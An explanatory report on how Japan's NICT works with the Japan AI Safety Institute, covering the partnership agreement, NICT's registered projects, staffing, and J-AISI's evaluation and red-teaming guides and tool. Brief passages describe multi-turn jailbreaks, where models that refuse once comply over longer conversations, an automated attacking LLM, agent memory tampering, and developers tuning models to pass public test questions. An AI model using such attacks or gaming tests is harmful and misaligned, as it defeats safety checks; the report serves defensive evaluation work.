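# NICT and the Japan AI Safety Institute

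## The two bodies and the agreement that links them

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which Japanese sources usually call AISI, is a government-related body that studies how to evaluate the safety of artificial intelligence. The Japanese government founded it on 14 February 2024 inside a public agency, IPA. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is a public research institute under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It is one of five public bodies that take part in J-AISI, and a written agreement in force since 6 August 2024 sets the terms on which they work together.

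According to the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up its own institute. When J-AISI was founded, the Cabinet Office (2024) said the institute's job was to examine methods for evaluating AI safety, and cited the American and British institutes as precedents.

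J-AISI now lists three tasks, which its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes most fully. It assists the government by researching AI safety, examining evaluation methods and developing standards. It acts as a national hub, gathering knowledge from industry and universities and bringing the organisations concerned together. It also works with similar institutes abroad towards an international consensus. In slides from June 2025, *生成AIの社会的影響について*, J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami (村上), gave a different third task, which was to cooperate with national research institutes, including by promoting partnership projects. By July 2026 that cooperation had become one line under the hub role. The move may mean little, since introductory slides change often.

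NICT has collected web text since 2008 and has built trial large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with 13 billion to 311 billion parameters. Both would be useful to a small evaluation body. Murakami also hoped that NICT would help close a gap in the international debate on AI safety. In her view, the debate has split into the very practical and the very abstract, and only researchers can bring the two together.

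### Twelve ministries and five organisations

Twelve ministries and agencies and five public organisations take part in J-AISI, according to its introductory slides from July (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The secretariat is housed in IPA, which long used the English name Information-technology Promotion Agency but appears in the slides as the Innovation Platform Agency. Each of the five organisations has a parent ministry and a seat on the Steering Committee, where J-AISI discusses its plans. The seats listed below come from the committee's March 2025 rules.

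| Organisation | Parent ministry | Who holds the committee seat |
|---|---|---|
| IPA | Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), with the Digital Agency | J-AISI's secretary general |
| NICT | Internal Affairs and Communications | A member of NICT's board |
| AIST, an industrial technology institute | METI | Head of its Digital Architecture Research Center |
| RIKEN, a natural sciences institute | Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology | Head of its Center for Computational Science |
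| National Institute of Informatics (NII) | Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology | Director of NII, or the head of its LLM research centre |

IPA and NICT thus answer to different ministries, and J-AISI has no power of its own to link them. Under private law it cannot act for itself, and the rights and duties that arise from the secretariat's work belong to IPA. Its funding also goes through IPA. According to the Cabinet Office's January 2026 slides, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, officials planned to transfer J-AISI's 8.8 billion yen share of a supplementary budget to METI, which would then pay it to IPA.

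AIST is closer to this chain than NICT is. When J-AISI opened, METI promised to support it through the knowledge and networks METI had built up with its own two bodies, IPA and AIST. The EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives the statement in English. NICT is under a different minister and has a separate budget. J-AISI can ask NICT for its researchers' time or results, but NICT can decline. J-AISI therefore needed a standing arrangement to avoid negotiating every request from scratch.

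A council of senior officials sits above J-AISI and considers government policy on AI safety. The Cabinet Office runs it under the *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議設置要綱* (Cabinet Office, 2024), and its members include NICT's president and the heads of the other four organisations. At the first meeting, on 29 February 2024, the minister in charge, Sanae Takaichi, asked the ministries and institutes to share knowledge and help J-AISI with staff (Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨*, 2024). A NICT board member attended. NICT's president, Hideyuki Tokuda, attended the second meeting online in June 2024 and the third, also online, in March 2025 (Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨*, 2025).

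In 2026 ministries also discussed J-AISI's future at the officers' meeting of the government's AI strategy promotion council. NICT is missing from the attendance lists in the Cabinet Office's *第 2 回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) for January and *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) for April. This is only weak evidence that NICT was absent, because the lists are plainly incomplete. They also omit Murakami and her deputy Suguru Nishimura, who gave presentations at those meetings.

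The Steering Committee handles J-AISI's own business. Murakami chairs it, and the ministries send officials of roughly section-chief rank. Under the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), the committee is supposed to meet about once a month and a smaller preparatory group about once a week. The preparatory group's members come from the Cabinet Office, METI, the two parent ministries of NICT, RIKEN and NII, and J-AISI's secretariat. NICT's parent ministry therefore takes part in the weekly discussion, but NICT itself attends only by invitation. This was partly visible in March 2026, when the Cabinet Office was preparing its plan for J-AISI. Officials heard from NICT separately on 9 March and took the plan to the preparatory group on 19 and 27 March.

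### What a partner agrees to

J-AISI presented a draft of the agreement to the council on 18 June 2024. The draft is unpublished, and the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2024) summarises the discussion in one sentence about the importance of safety and the participants' willingness to cooperate. The final text, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *日本ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュートパートナーシップ協定*, or Partnership Agreement, took effect seven weeks later. IPA is the agreement's founder, and the other organisations join the common text.

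To join under Article 5, a body must already be doing work that contributes to the Partnership's activities, accept the agreement, and be recommended by a ministry or agency. J-AISI's secretariat then checks the application and admits the applicant. Existing research can meet the first condition, so a partner need not start a new programme. The recommendation form does not require the ministry to be the applicant's parent ministry, though for NICT that would be the obvious choice. IPA, as founder, needs no recommendation. Partners pay no fee.

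Under Article 3, J-AISI and a partner may carry out joint research and surveys. The partner may also advise J-AISI on its activities or give it information about the partner's own work on AI safety. Both sides may publicise this work in Japan and abroad and coordinate with other organisations. The article also covers activities incidental to these. All of this applies only within the scope that J-AISI and the partner have agreed, so a partnership need not include every activity listed.

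Under Article 7, J-AISI's secretariat and the partner consult to find work within the agreed scope on which they could cooperate. If they agree on something, the Steering Committee discusses it and the secretariat registers it as a partnership project. J-AISI may then edit the information the partner supplies and publish it or report it to ministries, provided it makes clear whose work it is. Likewise, a partner that uses J-AISI's published material to present a project must name every organisation carrying it out. J-AISI may group related projects into "units" under Article 8, and under Article 9 it may give partners' researchers a title.

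Under Article 11, a partner keeps the copyright and other intellectual property in what it produces through the Partnership. If NICT develops an evaluation tool as a registered project, NICT owns the tool, and registration does not give J-AISI a licence to run it. The secretariat and all the partners share the copyright in works that arise from the secretariat's own activities under the Partnership. The secretariat manages that copyright, and any partner may copy or distribute the works with proper attribution. The article is less clear about who owns a patentable invention that J-AISI's staff and a partner's researchers make together, so a joint project of any size would probably need its own contract on that point.

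Article 12 forbids J-AISI and its partners to leak or misuse secrets they learn through the Partnership. If working together smoothly requires more than that, the disclosing and receiving parties must also sign a separate non-disclosure agreement. This limits evaluation work, because a research institute would hesitate to share unreleased test questions or details of a model's weaknesses under a one-line duty of secrecy.

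A partner can withdraw from the Partnership Agreement by notifying the secretariat and giving its reason, with no notice period or penalty. A partner also loses its status if it stops meeting an entry condition. Under Article 13, J-AISI's secretariat can revise or end the agreement by notifying the partners after the Steering Committee has discussed the matter. The article does not require every partner to consent. A partner that dislikes a revision can argue against it in the committee or withdraw.

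Under these articles, a partner promises to consult, keep secrets and give credit, but not to provide a fixed amount of money, staff or work. The application form has a box for what the applicant can contribute but none for a budget, a number of people or an end date. NICT could meet every obligation in the text without doing anything for J-AISI beyond the research it would have done anyway.

Paid work is arranged separately. In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office proposed using part of the supplementary budget to commission AIST to research the safety of robots that work alongside people. The same budget page lists no commission for NICT. Because the agreement is loose, institutes under different ministries could join without rearranging their budgets or asking permission to divert staff, but J-AISI cannot plan around a partner's contribution until the partner has separately agreed to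 make it.

### One steering committee or two

Several of these steps depend on a steering committee, and it is not obvious which one. Article 6 provides for an "AISI Partnership Steering Committee", made up of the partners, J-AISI and other people appointed under separate rules. J-AISI's organisation charts show only an "AISI Steering Committee".

The committee in Article 6 may well be the AISI Steering Committee. Murakami's June 2025 chart lists the partners and the ministries' section chiefs as members of the Steering Committee. Article 6 would produce the same membership if the separate rules added the ministries. Neither that chart nor the July 2026 version shows a second committee.

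The AISI Steering Committee is older than the agreement, however. J-AISI had draft rules for it by 25 April 2024. The draft, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱（案）* (2024), included a place for NICT but left the representative's post blank. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024) shows that the committee had reached its second meeting by 4 June. The agreement came into force two months later. The committee rules that J-AISI issued in March 2025 do not mention the Partnership or Article 6, and they define the committee's task as discussing important matters in J-AISI's business.

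Most likely one group does both jobs, under two sets of rules that do not refer to each other. This has some practical importance because registering a project and revising the agreement both go through the Article 6 committee. If that is the committee in J-AISI's charts, officials from a dozen ministries are present when NICT's projects are discussed. If it is a separate body, the partners have their own forum, which J-AISI leaves out of its charts.

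### The "virtual organization"

In its 2025 status report, dated 31 March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) says its "multi-layered" governance system makes it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly. It calls itself a "virtual organization", which seems to mean that its parts belong to other bodies. Because so many organisations are involved, it must work under differing policies and systems for managing information. J-AISI also reports a national shortage of AI specialists and says that civil-service conditions limit hiring.

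J-AISI's complaint is candid for a public body, though it gives no example of a late decision or a stalled project. J-AISI also had a reason to complain at the time, since ministers and the governing party were debating how far to enlarge it. The complaint is still plausible, because a proposal that concerns NICT's research may involve J-AISI's secretariat, IPA as its legal person, the Steering Committee, NICT and two parent ministries. Confidential data would add a further contract.

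The Cabinet Office reached a related conclusion a week later but explained it differently. In its assessment, J-AISI has not become the command post for the national research institutes and only uses results from its partners, including NICT. Officials attributed J-AISI's weaknesses to a shortage of staff and money. That can only be part of the explanation, because the Partnership Agreement gives J-AISI no authority to command anyone. With twice the staff, J-AISI would still need NICT's consent for each project. The plan partly reflects this. It proposes a regular exchange of views with the partners, a survey of their existing work so that J-AISI can look for gaps, and, if necessary, a revision of the agreement. The Cabinet Office would also consider becoming a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, which requires a change in the law.

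The agreement and the committee rules entitle NICT to register projects, keep what it makes, sit on the Steering Committee and leave when it likes. It is less clear whether NICT uses these channels. Council minutes list its president as present at two meetings but record no remarks by him. The comments that the Cabinet Office collected in early 2026 included a request, from a source it does not identify, for a continuing forum in which the partners could speak frankly. On paper, the partners had already been entitled to a seat in such a forum, about once a month, for more than a year.

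## The projects and people that NICT contributes

J-AISI published a register of its partners' work in September 2025. The English edition (J-AISI, 2025) lists 20 projects: six from NII, four each from NICT and RIKEN, and three each from AIST and IPA. Each project has one slide, which gives the body responsible, the kind of output expected, and the dates of registration and last update. The slides have no field for budget, staff or J-AISI's own part in the work.

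J-AISI's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025), the Japanese edition of the register, shows that 14 of the 20 projects joined in August 2024, the month the Partnership Agreement took effect. Five more joined in September and October, and the last, an NII project, joined in June 2025. Partners could hardly have devised 19 new projects in three months, and several were clearly older. RIKEN lists papers from 2022, and NICT lists a consortium it announced in August 2023, six months before J-AISI existed.

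The English edition gives 23 May 2025 as the date of the last update to all four of NICT's entries. The Japanese edition calls the same date a confirmation date, so NICT may have checked the slides that day without changing them. The Japan AI Safety Institute's partnership page still offered a single register in August 2026, and no later edition seems to be public, so anything NICT began after May 2025 is missing from the register.

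### Training on data that stays where it is

NICT belongs to a consortium of ten organisations, including KDDI, NEC, TOPPAN and Sakura Internet, that is building a platform for training AI on private or confidential data. The owners of such data often cannot share it, so the consortium uses federated learning, which sends the model to each owner to be trained there.

A central server in the cloud sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and returns the adjusted parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines these into a new model and sends it out again, and the cycle repeats. In the commonest version the server takes a weighted average. If participant *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* records in total, and its training produces the parameters *w*ₖ, the new model is

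*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

If a hospital with 1,000 records arrives at 0.2 for one parameter and a hospital with 3,000 records arrives at 0.6, the server sets the parameter to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. It does this without receiving any of the records.

The participants' devices differ in power, their data may be scarce or unbalanced, and an averaged model may not suit any of them well. The consortium is working on these three problems and on models that combine different kinds of data.

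J-AISI's definition of AI safety includes preventing the inappropriate use of personal data, so the project reasonably belongs in the register. However, the protection is incomplete, because an attacker can sometimes work out details of the training data from the returned parameters. Developers often add encryption or random noise for this reason, but J-AISI's summary leaves out which of these the consortium uses. The project is also of little use to evaluators, because federated learning is a way of building a model, and a model built this way can still give dangerous or false answers.

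### Checking an LLM against the web

NICT's fact-checking project relates to safety much more directly. LLMs are prone to hallucination, presenting false statements as fact. NICT is developing a tool to catch these statements using WISDOM X, a question-answering system it built earlier and opened to the public. WISDOM X finds its answers by searching web pages.

According to J-AISI's clearest description of the method, which is in Japanese, the tool splits an LLM's text into parts and writes questions to test each part. It then puts the questions to WISDOM X and compares the answers with what the LLM wrote.

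In NICT's example, its own LLM wrote the plot of an imaginary film about Motoori Norinaga, a Japanese scholar of the Edo period. No web page can confirm the whole plot, but because Norinaga was a real person, the plot includes historical claims that a search can test. Suppose the LLM wrote that Norinaga produced his commentary on the *Kojiki*, Japan's oldest surviving chronicle, in Kyoto. The tool would pick out that claim and search for where he wrote the commentary. Web pages would give his home town, Matsusaka, so the tool would mark the sentence as doubtful.

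The film is a good test because it mixes invention with fact, but this also makes checking harder. If the LLM gives Norinaga a fictional apprentice, WISDOM X will find no trace of him, and the tool must not treat that as an error. It has to distinguish claims that web pages contradict from claims they don't mention. The tool also measures agreement with web pages, so it would pass a mistake that many pages repeat.

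NICT has considered the reliability of web pages and would like to combine the tool with schemes such as Originator Profile, which supply trustworthy information about who published a page. J-AISI writes in English that NICT plans to create such tools, but in Japanese it describes them only as an idea. The slide illustrates work in progress and gives no error rate. This entry turned out to matter more than its one slide suggests, because NICT's later evaluation systems build on WISDOM X.

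### Japanese text for training

NICT also supplies Japanese text to companies and universities that train LLMs. By 2025 it had collected about 880 terabytes from the web, which J-AISI equates to 4.4 billion paperbacks. Most of this text is unusable in raw form, so NICT strips out the HTML tags and extracts passages that read like published prose. It has built several datasets by varying the conditions, and it used its trial LLMs to compare them and improve the cleaning.

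The largest dataset holds 22.9 terabytes, or about 2.6% of the raw collection. According to a footnote in the register, NICT had not yet removed discriminatory expressions from it. An LLM trained on such expressions can reproduce them, so a company using the dataset would have to filter it first or correct the model afterwards. It is unclear whether NICT gives this version to anyone.

J-AISI says the project is meant to strengthen Japan's ability to develop LLMs. It mentions only legal safeguards, namely that NICT follows the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright, and the law on personal information. The project could be called safety work because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training text, and J-AISI treats data quality as part of its field. That argument is weaker while the discriminatory text remains. Good training data might make Japanese models safer,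 but here NICT is mainly supplying data to developers.

### International work

NICT's remaining entry, "Global Collaboration", covers two unrelated subjects. One is the Tokyo Expert Support Center of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that brings together experts from governments and elsewhere. The centre was established in July 2024 and supports the experts' projects. It could tell J-AISI what GPAI's members are saying about safety and analyse debates in international organisations. In return, J-AISI might share its evaluation methods and its classification of AI terms. The two could also present Japan's safety work and evaluation methods at international expert meetings. J-AISI gives the example of a workshop in Tokyo in May 2025.

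This is the only one of NICT's four entries that describes an exchange with J-AISI. But it refers to "potential contributions" and "expected collaboration", and its list of results is empty.

The other half covers NICT's own research links in AI safety and security. NICT runs joint projects with several organisations in North America, with National Taiwan University and others in Asia, and with Telecom SudParis and others in Europe. It takes interns from its Asian and European partners. It was also considering sending researchers to North America for long stays, as it has done before. These links could be valuable to J-AISI, which needs foreign contacts. But J-AISI names no research topics, so readers can't judge how much of the work concerns safety.

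### What the other partners registered

| Partner | Projects | Main subjects | Expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NII | 6 | Safety datasets, tests of Japanese-language models, misinformation, red teaming | Datasets, papers, test results |
| NICT | 4 | Federated learning, fact-checking, training text, international links | A platform, a tool, text, workshops, papers |
| RIKEN | 4 | Fairness, learning theory, attacks on AI, governance of AI in science | Mostly papers |
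| AIST | 3 | Standards, evaluation technology, tests for particular industries | Guidelines, software, benchmarks |
| IPA | 3 | Data quality, digital skills, AI security | Guidelines, examinations, reports |

NII's work is the closest to a safety institute's daily work. Its AnswerCarefully dataset contains 1,800 questions with model answers, all written by people, and sorts them into 56 kinds of harm. Some questions concern dangers that a translated foreign test would miss, such as the Japanese telephone fraud in which the caller pretends to be a relative. NII set aside 336 of the questions for evaluation and the rest for training. To find out where automatic scoring goes wrong, it had experienced assessors judge 12 AI systems' answers to 183 questions from the dataset's first version, with three assessors for each answer.

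According to the Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan for the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), NII built a dataset to make the output of Japanese LLMs safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. The plan includes no comparable example from NICT.

In three connected projects, AIST writes guidelines, develops technology to test whether systems meet them, tries the tests out in particular industries, and uses the results to revise the guidelines. It also wants to align J-AISI's standards with international ones. RIKEN's work is more theoretical. In one study, its researchers used a machine-learning system to show people the bias in their own decisions. Some participants doubted that the system was fair, but it still led them to reconsider. IPA's projects include a guidebook on data quality, a survey of AI security, and changes to its examinations for computer engineers.

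NICT's four entries look miscellaneous compared with those from AIST and NII, which both registered work that J-AISI could put into a guide or a test with few changes. Of NICT's entries, only the fact-checking tool could be used this way, and it was unfinished.

Only one of the 20 entries, NII's project on automated red teaming, names J-AISI as a joint author. Red teaming means testing an AI system from an attacker's point of view. Some models refuse a dangerous request in a single message but comply over a longer conversation. NII and J-AISI want an attacking LLM to hold such conversations automatically. It would use each reply to plan its next attempt, drawing on tactics that have worked for human testers. By the time of the register, they had surveyed earlier methods.

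All four of NICT's entries in the register name only NICT. Joint research is the first activity listed in the Partnership Agreement, so one joint project in 20 is a weak result after a year. NICT and J-AISI may still have had contact through advice and informal meetings, which the register would not record.

The register also isn't a full list of NICT's safety research. In her June 2025 slides for the Japan AI Safety Institute, Murakami gave three examples of this research: the fact-checking tool, the training text, and a study of evaluation criteria for different types of safety. The study has no entry of its own, although it sounds closer to J-AISI's work than most of what NICT registered.

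NII also now contributes more than the register lists. In October 2025 J-AISI launched a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, with separate groups for subjects such as misinformation, security and robotics. According to slides AIST (2025) published from a symposium that month, NII's safety group was paying for the first year, and J-AISI was to provide the administration and take over the budget from 2026. Anyone could join as an unpaid volunteer, and the organisers hoped for help from all the partners, so NICT researchers may well be taking part.

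### Staff and secondment

Murakami's June 2025 chart shows that a partner's people can join J-AISI's work through a committee seat, a concurrent post or a secondment. NICT has a seat on the Steering Committee. According to Murakami's May 2026 slides for J-AISI, NICT is also an observer in the working group where companies try out safety evaluation. All the ministries and the other four organisations are observers too, so this role means little by itself.

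Someone with a concurrent post works for J-AISI while keeping a job elsewhere. For a secondment, according to J-AISI's recruitment guide of December 2025, the home organisation signs a contract with IPA, which reimburses it at IPA's own salary rates. Secondees normally work full time and report back to their employer one day a month. Highly specialised people can come for two or three days a week, which would probably suit a NICT researcher with experiments to run. J-AISI also appoints individual experts, paid by the hour. Article 9 of the Partnership Agreement also allows for a research title, though no list of holders seems to be public.

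The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) needs NICT's help because it has few staff. Its latest status report lists about 30 in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with roughly 200 at the British institute. The recruitment guide gives 35, of whom 20 were full-time, and the Cabinet Office gives 31. The figures may differ only because they count part-time and concurrent posts differently.

In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a national AI plan to expand J-AISI quickly to about twice its size. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had set a longer-term goal of 200 people, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office has a slower timetable of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. In May 2026 Murakami still described the growth to 60 as a plan.

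Part of the increase is supposed to come from ministries. From mid-February 2026, the Cabinet Office asked them for 13 secondees, each for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, three would work on security, and three would help run J-AISI. One would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI. The Cabinet Office's January 2026 slides had allowed for staff from independent administrative agencies, the legal category NICT belongs to. NICT could therefore fill some of these posts, but there is no public sign that it has.

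There is also no public figure for the number of NICT staff at J-AISI. The Cabinet Office notes that the 31 include people from IPA and RIKEN who hold concurrent posts, and does not mention NICT. This does not prove that NICT has no staff there, since the note may give only the main examples. J-AISI's July 2026 slides name five executives and connect none of them with NICT. The nearest link is Murakami's deputy, Suguru Nishimura, who once worked at NICT's parent ministry. J-AISI does not publish the home institutions of its ordinary staff, so a NICT researcher could be working there part-time without outsiders knowing.

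In June 2025, Murakami set out what J-AISI expects of NICT. Her last slide on the subject is about research, and she did not ask for staff. She wrote that AI safety has as many topics as AI technology has branches, and that every branch is still exploratory. The topics range from the practical risks of real systems to pure theory, and she hoped NICT would help close the gap between the two. She named no project, deliverable or date. Her view of the field is so broad that almost anything NICT does with AI could count as a contribution, including a collection of web text that it began in 2008.

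## NICT's part in the evaluation and red-teaming guides

J-AISI gives companies practical advice in two guides. The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety covers what to check in an AI system, and the Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety covers how to plan and run a red-teaming exercise. Both are for companies that develop or supply AI systems, especially the managers who run such projects and the executives responsible for them.

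The public evidence doesn't show that NICT helped to write the guides, though NICT builds LLMs and studies AI security. J-AISI is the only author listed on the covers, and the current reference lists include nothing by NICT. NICT may have commented on drafts, but J-AISI's papers show no sign of this.

The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first edition of its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* on 18 September 2024. A week later it published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* and version 1.01 of the evaluation guide. In August 2026 it still listed version 1.10 as its latest red-teaming guide.

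| Date | Evaluation guide | Red-teaming guide |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2024 | 1.00 | |
| 25 September 2024 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 28 March 2025 | 1.10, with checks for systems that handle images | |
| 31 March 2025 | | 1.10, with a worked exercise and attacks that use images |
| 7 July 2026 | 1.20, with checks for AI agents | |

### What evaluators check

J-AISI started from the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and NICT's parent ministry publish together. It chose six of the guidelines' ten principles as the key elements of AI safety: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It then searched American, British and Singaporean publications for points relevant to at least one of the six. The resulting *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) lists ten "evaluation perspectives". In July 2026 J-AISI added an eleventh for AI agents, which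 are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction.

| Perspective | What the evaluator hopes to find |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | The system withholds abusive language and material useful for crime or terrorism |
| Misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | There is a way to check its facts, and it does not push users into decisions that harm them |
| Fairness and inclusion | Its answers are free of harmful bias and easy to read |
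| High-risk and unintended use | People stay safe even if someone uses it in a risky field or for a purpose its makers did not plan |
| Privacy protection | It does not reveal personal data, including data from its training text |
| Security | Attackers cannot make it leak secrets, change its behaviour or shut it down |
| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an answer, as far as is technically reasonable |
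| Robustness | It remains stable when the input contains typing errors, garbled text or hostile prompts |
| Data quality | Its data is accurate and balanced, and the developer knows where the data came from |
| Verifiability | Logs and documents let an evaluator check its history and behaviour |
| Observation and control (agents only) | People can see what an agent is doing, and can stop or correct it |

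J-AISI gives sample questions for each perspective but sets no pass marks. For toxic output, for example, evaluators can measure how offensive a system's answers are but must decide for themselves what score is acceptable.

Two of NICT's registered projects are relevant to the guides. Under misinformation, J-AISI wants developers to have some way to check an LLM's output against the facts, which NICT's unfinished fact-checking tool is meant to do. J-AISI's sample checks are simpler. An evaluator can ask several LLMs the same factual question and see whether the answers agree, or compare an answer with the documents the system looked up. Agreement between LLMs is weak evidence, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar training text. NICT's tool would add a separate check against the web.

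The other relevant project is NICT's supply of Japanese training text. Evaluators checking data quality ask whether the data contains offensive language. NICT's largest dataset would probably fail that check, at least in the form NICT registered, which still contained discriminatory expressions. The July 2026 guide mentions neither project.

Version 1.10 added sample questions for systems that handle images as well as text. A picture and a caption that each look harmless may be harmful together, so the evaluator has to test the combination. If a user uploads a photograph of someone's face and asks for the person's name and address, the system should refuse. A request for pictures of engineers should not produce only men. J-AISI recognises that newer systems also handle speech, but the added questions are mainly about images.

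The 2026 revision made a larger change by adding checks on whether the operator can monitor an agent while it runs and step in. After reviewing the literature on agents and interviewing experts, J-AISI had concluded that preventive measures, such as limiting an agent's permissions, would not be enough. Evaluators should look, for example, for ways to detect tampering with the agent's memory or a gradual drift from the user's goal. If an agent starts a risky task such as deleting files and something looks wrong, a person should be able to stop it.

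J-AISI left partly open whether developers should keep an agent's written reasoning. The reasoning can help to explain a failure, but some people argue on safety grounds that developers should not collect or keep it. J-AISI suggests that a developer who does keep it could encrypt it and decrypt it only to investigate a fault.

### How a red-teaming exercise runs

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into 15 steps across three stages.

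The first stage is preparation. The company decides to hold an exercise, forms a red team, secures a budget and staff, and hires outside testers if it needs them. The team then studies the target system, agrees on the scope and timetable, and prepares a test environment. It also decides whom to alert if something goes wrong.

In the second stage, the team works out which kinds of harm matter and what information the system must protect. It uses this to develop attack scenarios and carries them out, first with individual prompts and then against the whole system. It keeps records so that testers can repeat a successful attack and check whether a fix has worked. Afterwards the company closes the testers' temporary accounts and restores any defences it had relaxed.

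J-AISI warns against relying only on automated attack tools and recommends manual testing as well, because the tools mainly show how an LLM responds to prompts. The damage a bad response can do depends on what the LLM is connected to. An LLM with access to customer records is more dangerous than one without, even if both fail the same prompt test.

The third stage covers the results and repairs. The red team reports what it found, and the system's managers add an assessment of the business risk and draw up an improvement plan. If the team finds a serious and urgent weakness, they act on it without waiting for the report. Repairs are hard to confirm because an LLM may respond differently to the same prompt. J-AISI suggests several layers of defence, such as input and output filters, and further red teaming after release.

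Version 1.10 of the guide illustrates the method with an exercise that J-AISI carried out on a prototype. The prototype used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the LLM along with the user's question. J-AISI's sample final report lists company know-how and personal data as the information to protect, and its timetable covers four months. J-AISI also published sample scenarios, a sample report from the testers and a commentary on each stage. These should help a company that has never run such an exercise, since the main guide is fairly general.

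For defences against attacks, the 2026 evaluation guide refers readers to the red-teaming guide, which is 15 months older and covers LLM systems in general. A company that wants to red-team an agent therefore has older advice on how to run the test than on what to check.

### Who wrote the guides

J-AISI's secretariat has a framework team that works on evaluation and a technology team that works on red teaming, according to slides J-AISI prepared for the Steering Committee in October 2024. These teams probably produced the guides. The July 2026 edition of the evaluation guide lists no individual authors, drafting committee or advisers. It also doesn't name the experts J-AISI interviewed about agents, so a NICT researcher could have been among them.

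The dates also make it unlikely that NICT drafted the first editions as a partner. The Partnership Agreement took effect only six weeks before J-AISI published the evaluation guide. The October slides reproduce a plan from the committee's June meeting that already included both documents. J-AISI had therefore planned the guides, and probably begun writing them, before NICT could join the Partnership.

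NICT could still have commented, either in the Steering Committee or by using a partner's right to advise J-AISI. The October slides present both guides as finished and announce revisions, but they are not minutes, so they would not record a remark by NICT's representative about a draft. NICT had another opportunity to comment before March 2025, while J-AISI was preparing version 1.10. It's quite possible that NICT saw drafts and had nothing to add.

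Neither J-AISI's July 2026 evaluation guide nor its red-teaming guide lists anything by NICT in its references. Both cite AIST's guideline on the quality of machine learning, and the evaluation guide takes its definition of an LLM from it. The red-teaming guide lists eight testing tools, from Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, the British institute and others, but none from a Japanese body.

The lists may be incomplete, since J-AISI says it surveyed many more papers for the 2026 revision than it names. Even so, the guides show visible influence from AIST but not from NICT. NICT's parent ministry influenced them through the AI Guidelines for Business, but that isn't evidence that NICT itself worked on them.

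J-AISI also published *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), which describes eleven main types of attack on AI systems and connects them to their effects. The paper sorts these effects by the three standard aims of computer security: keeping information secret, keeping systems and data intact, and keeping services running. For example, a leak breaches the first aim, and an attack that exhausts a system's computing resources breaches the third.

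All three authors give J-AISI and IPA as their affiliations. Someone on secondment from NICT might do the same, but there is no reason to suspect that any of them has a NICT background. The paper expands on a document that J-AISI published in March 2025 and cites in its red-teaming guide. J-AISI says NICT's parent ministry used that document as reference material at the first meeting of its AI security subcommittee, so in this case J-AISI was supplying security expertise to the ministry.

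### The open-source evaluation tool

In September 2025 J-AISI released free software for companies that find the guides hard to turn into tests. It tests AI models and systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies adapt the code and build their own tools from it.

According to an April 2026 report by a task force of the Japan AI Safety Institute, the software comes with 258 test questions, each paired with a description of what a good answer should do. The software sends a question to the system under test, and a second AI model judges whether the answer fits the description. If a company asks its chatbot 20 questions about privacy and the second model accepts 17 of the answers, the chatbot scores 85% on that part.

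Some matters, such as who is responsible for a system, don't show up in its answers, so a person completes a checklist of 92 questions about them. The software uses preset weights to combine the two kinds of result into a score for each of the ten original perspectives. Companies can also add questions for their own industry.

J-AISI sets no pass mark here either, because a medical system, for example, needs a higher standard than a shopping assistant. The tool is mainly for comparing a system before and after a change. Limiting the scores to this use is sensible because the AI judge can make mistakes and the system's answers can vary between runs. The questions are also public, so a developer could tune a model to pass them without making it much safer. NICT's later work on writing questions automatically could reduce that problem, but it isn't part of this tool.

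J-AISI describes the tool as its own work and does not credit NICT. It had planned the tool by October 2024, when it told the Steering Committee that it would build on existing open-source programs. It also planned a study of how LLMs could automate safety evaluation, including red teaming. The committee slides list NICT's registered projects but show no role for NICT in either of these.

NICT also seems to have had no part in the task force that J-AISI set up in October 2025 to improve the tool. The task force met monthly until March 2026, with Mitsubishi Research Institute as its secretariat. The report names eleven members, all companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft. The list ends with "and others", but J-AISI chose the members from businesses, so the unnamed members are unlikely to include a public research institute like NICT.

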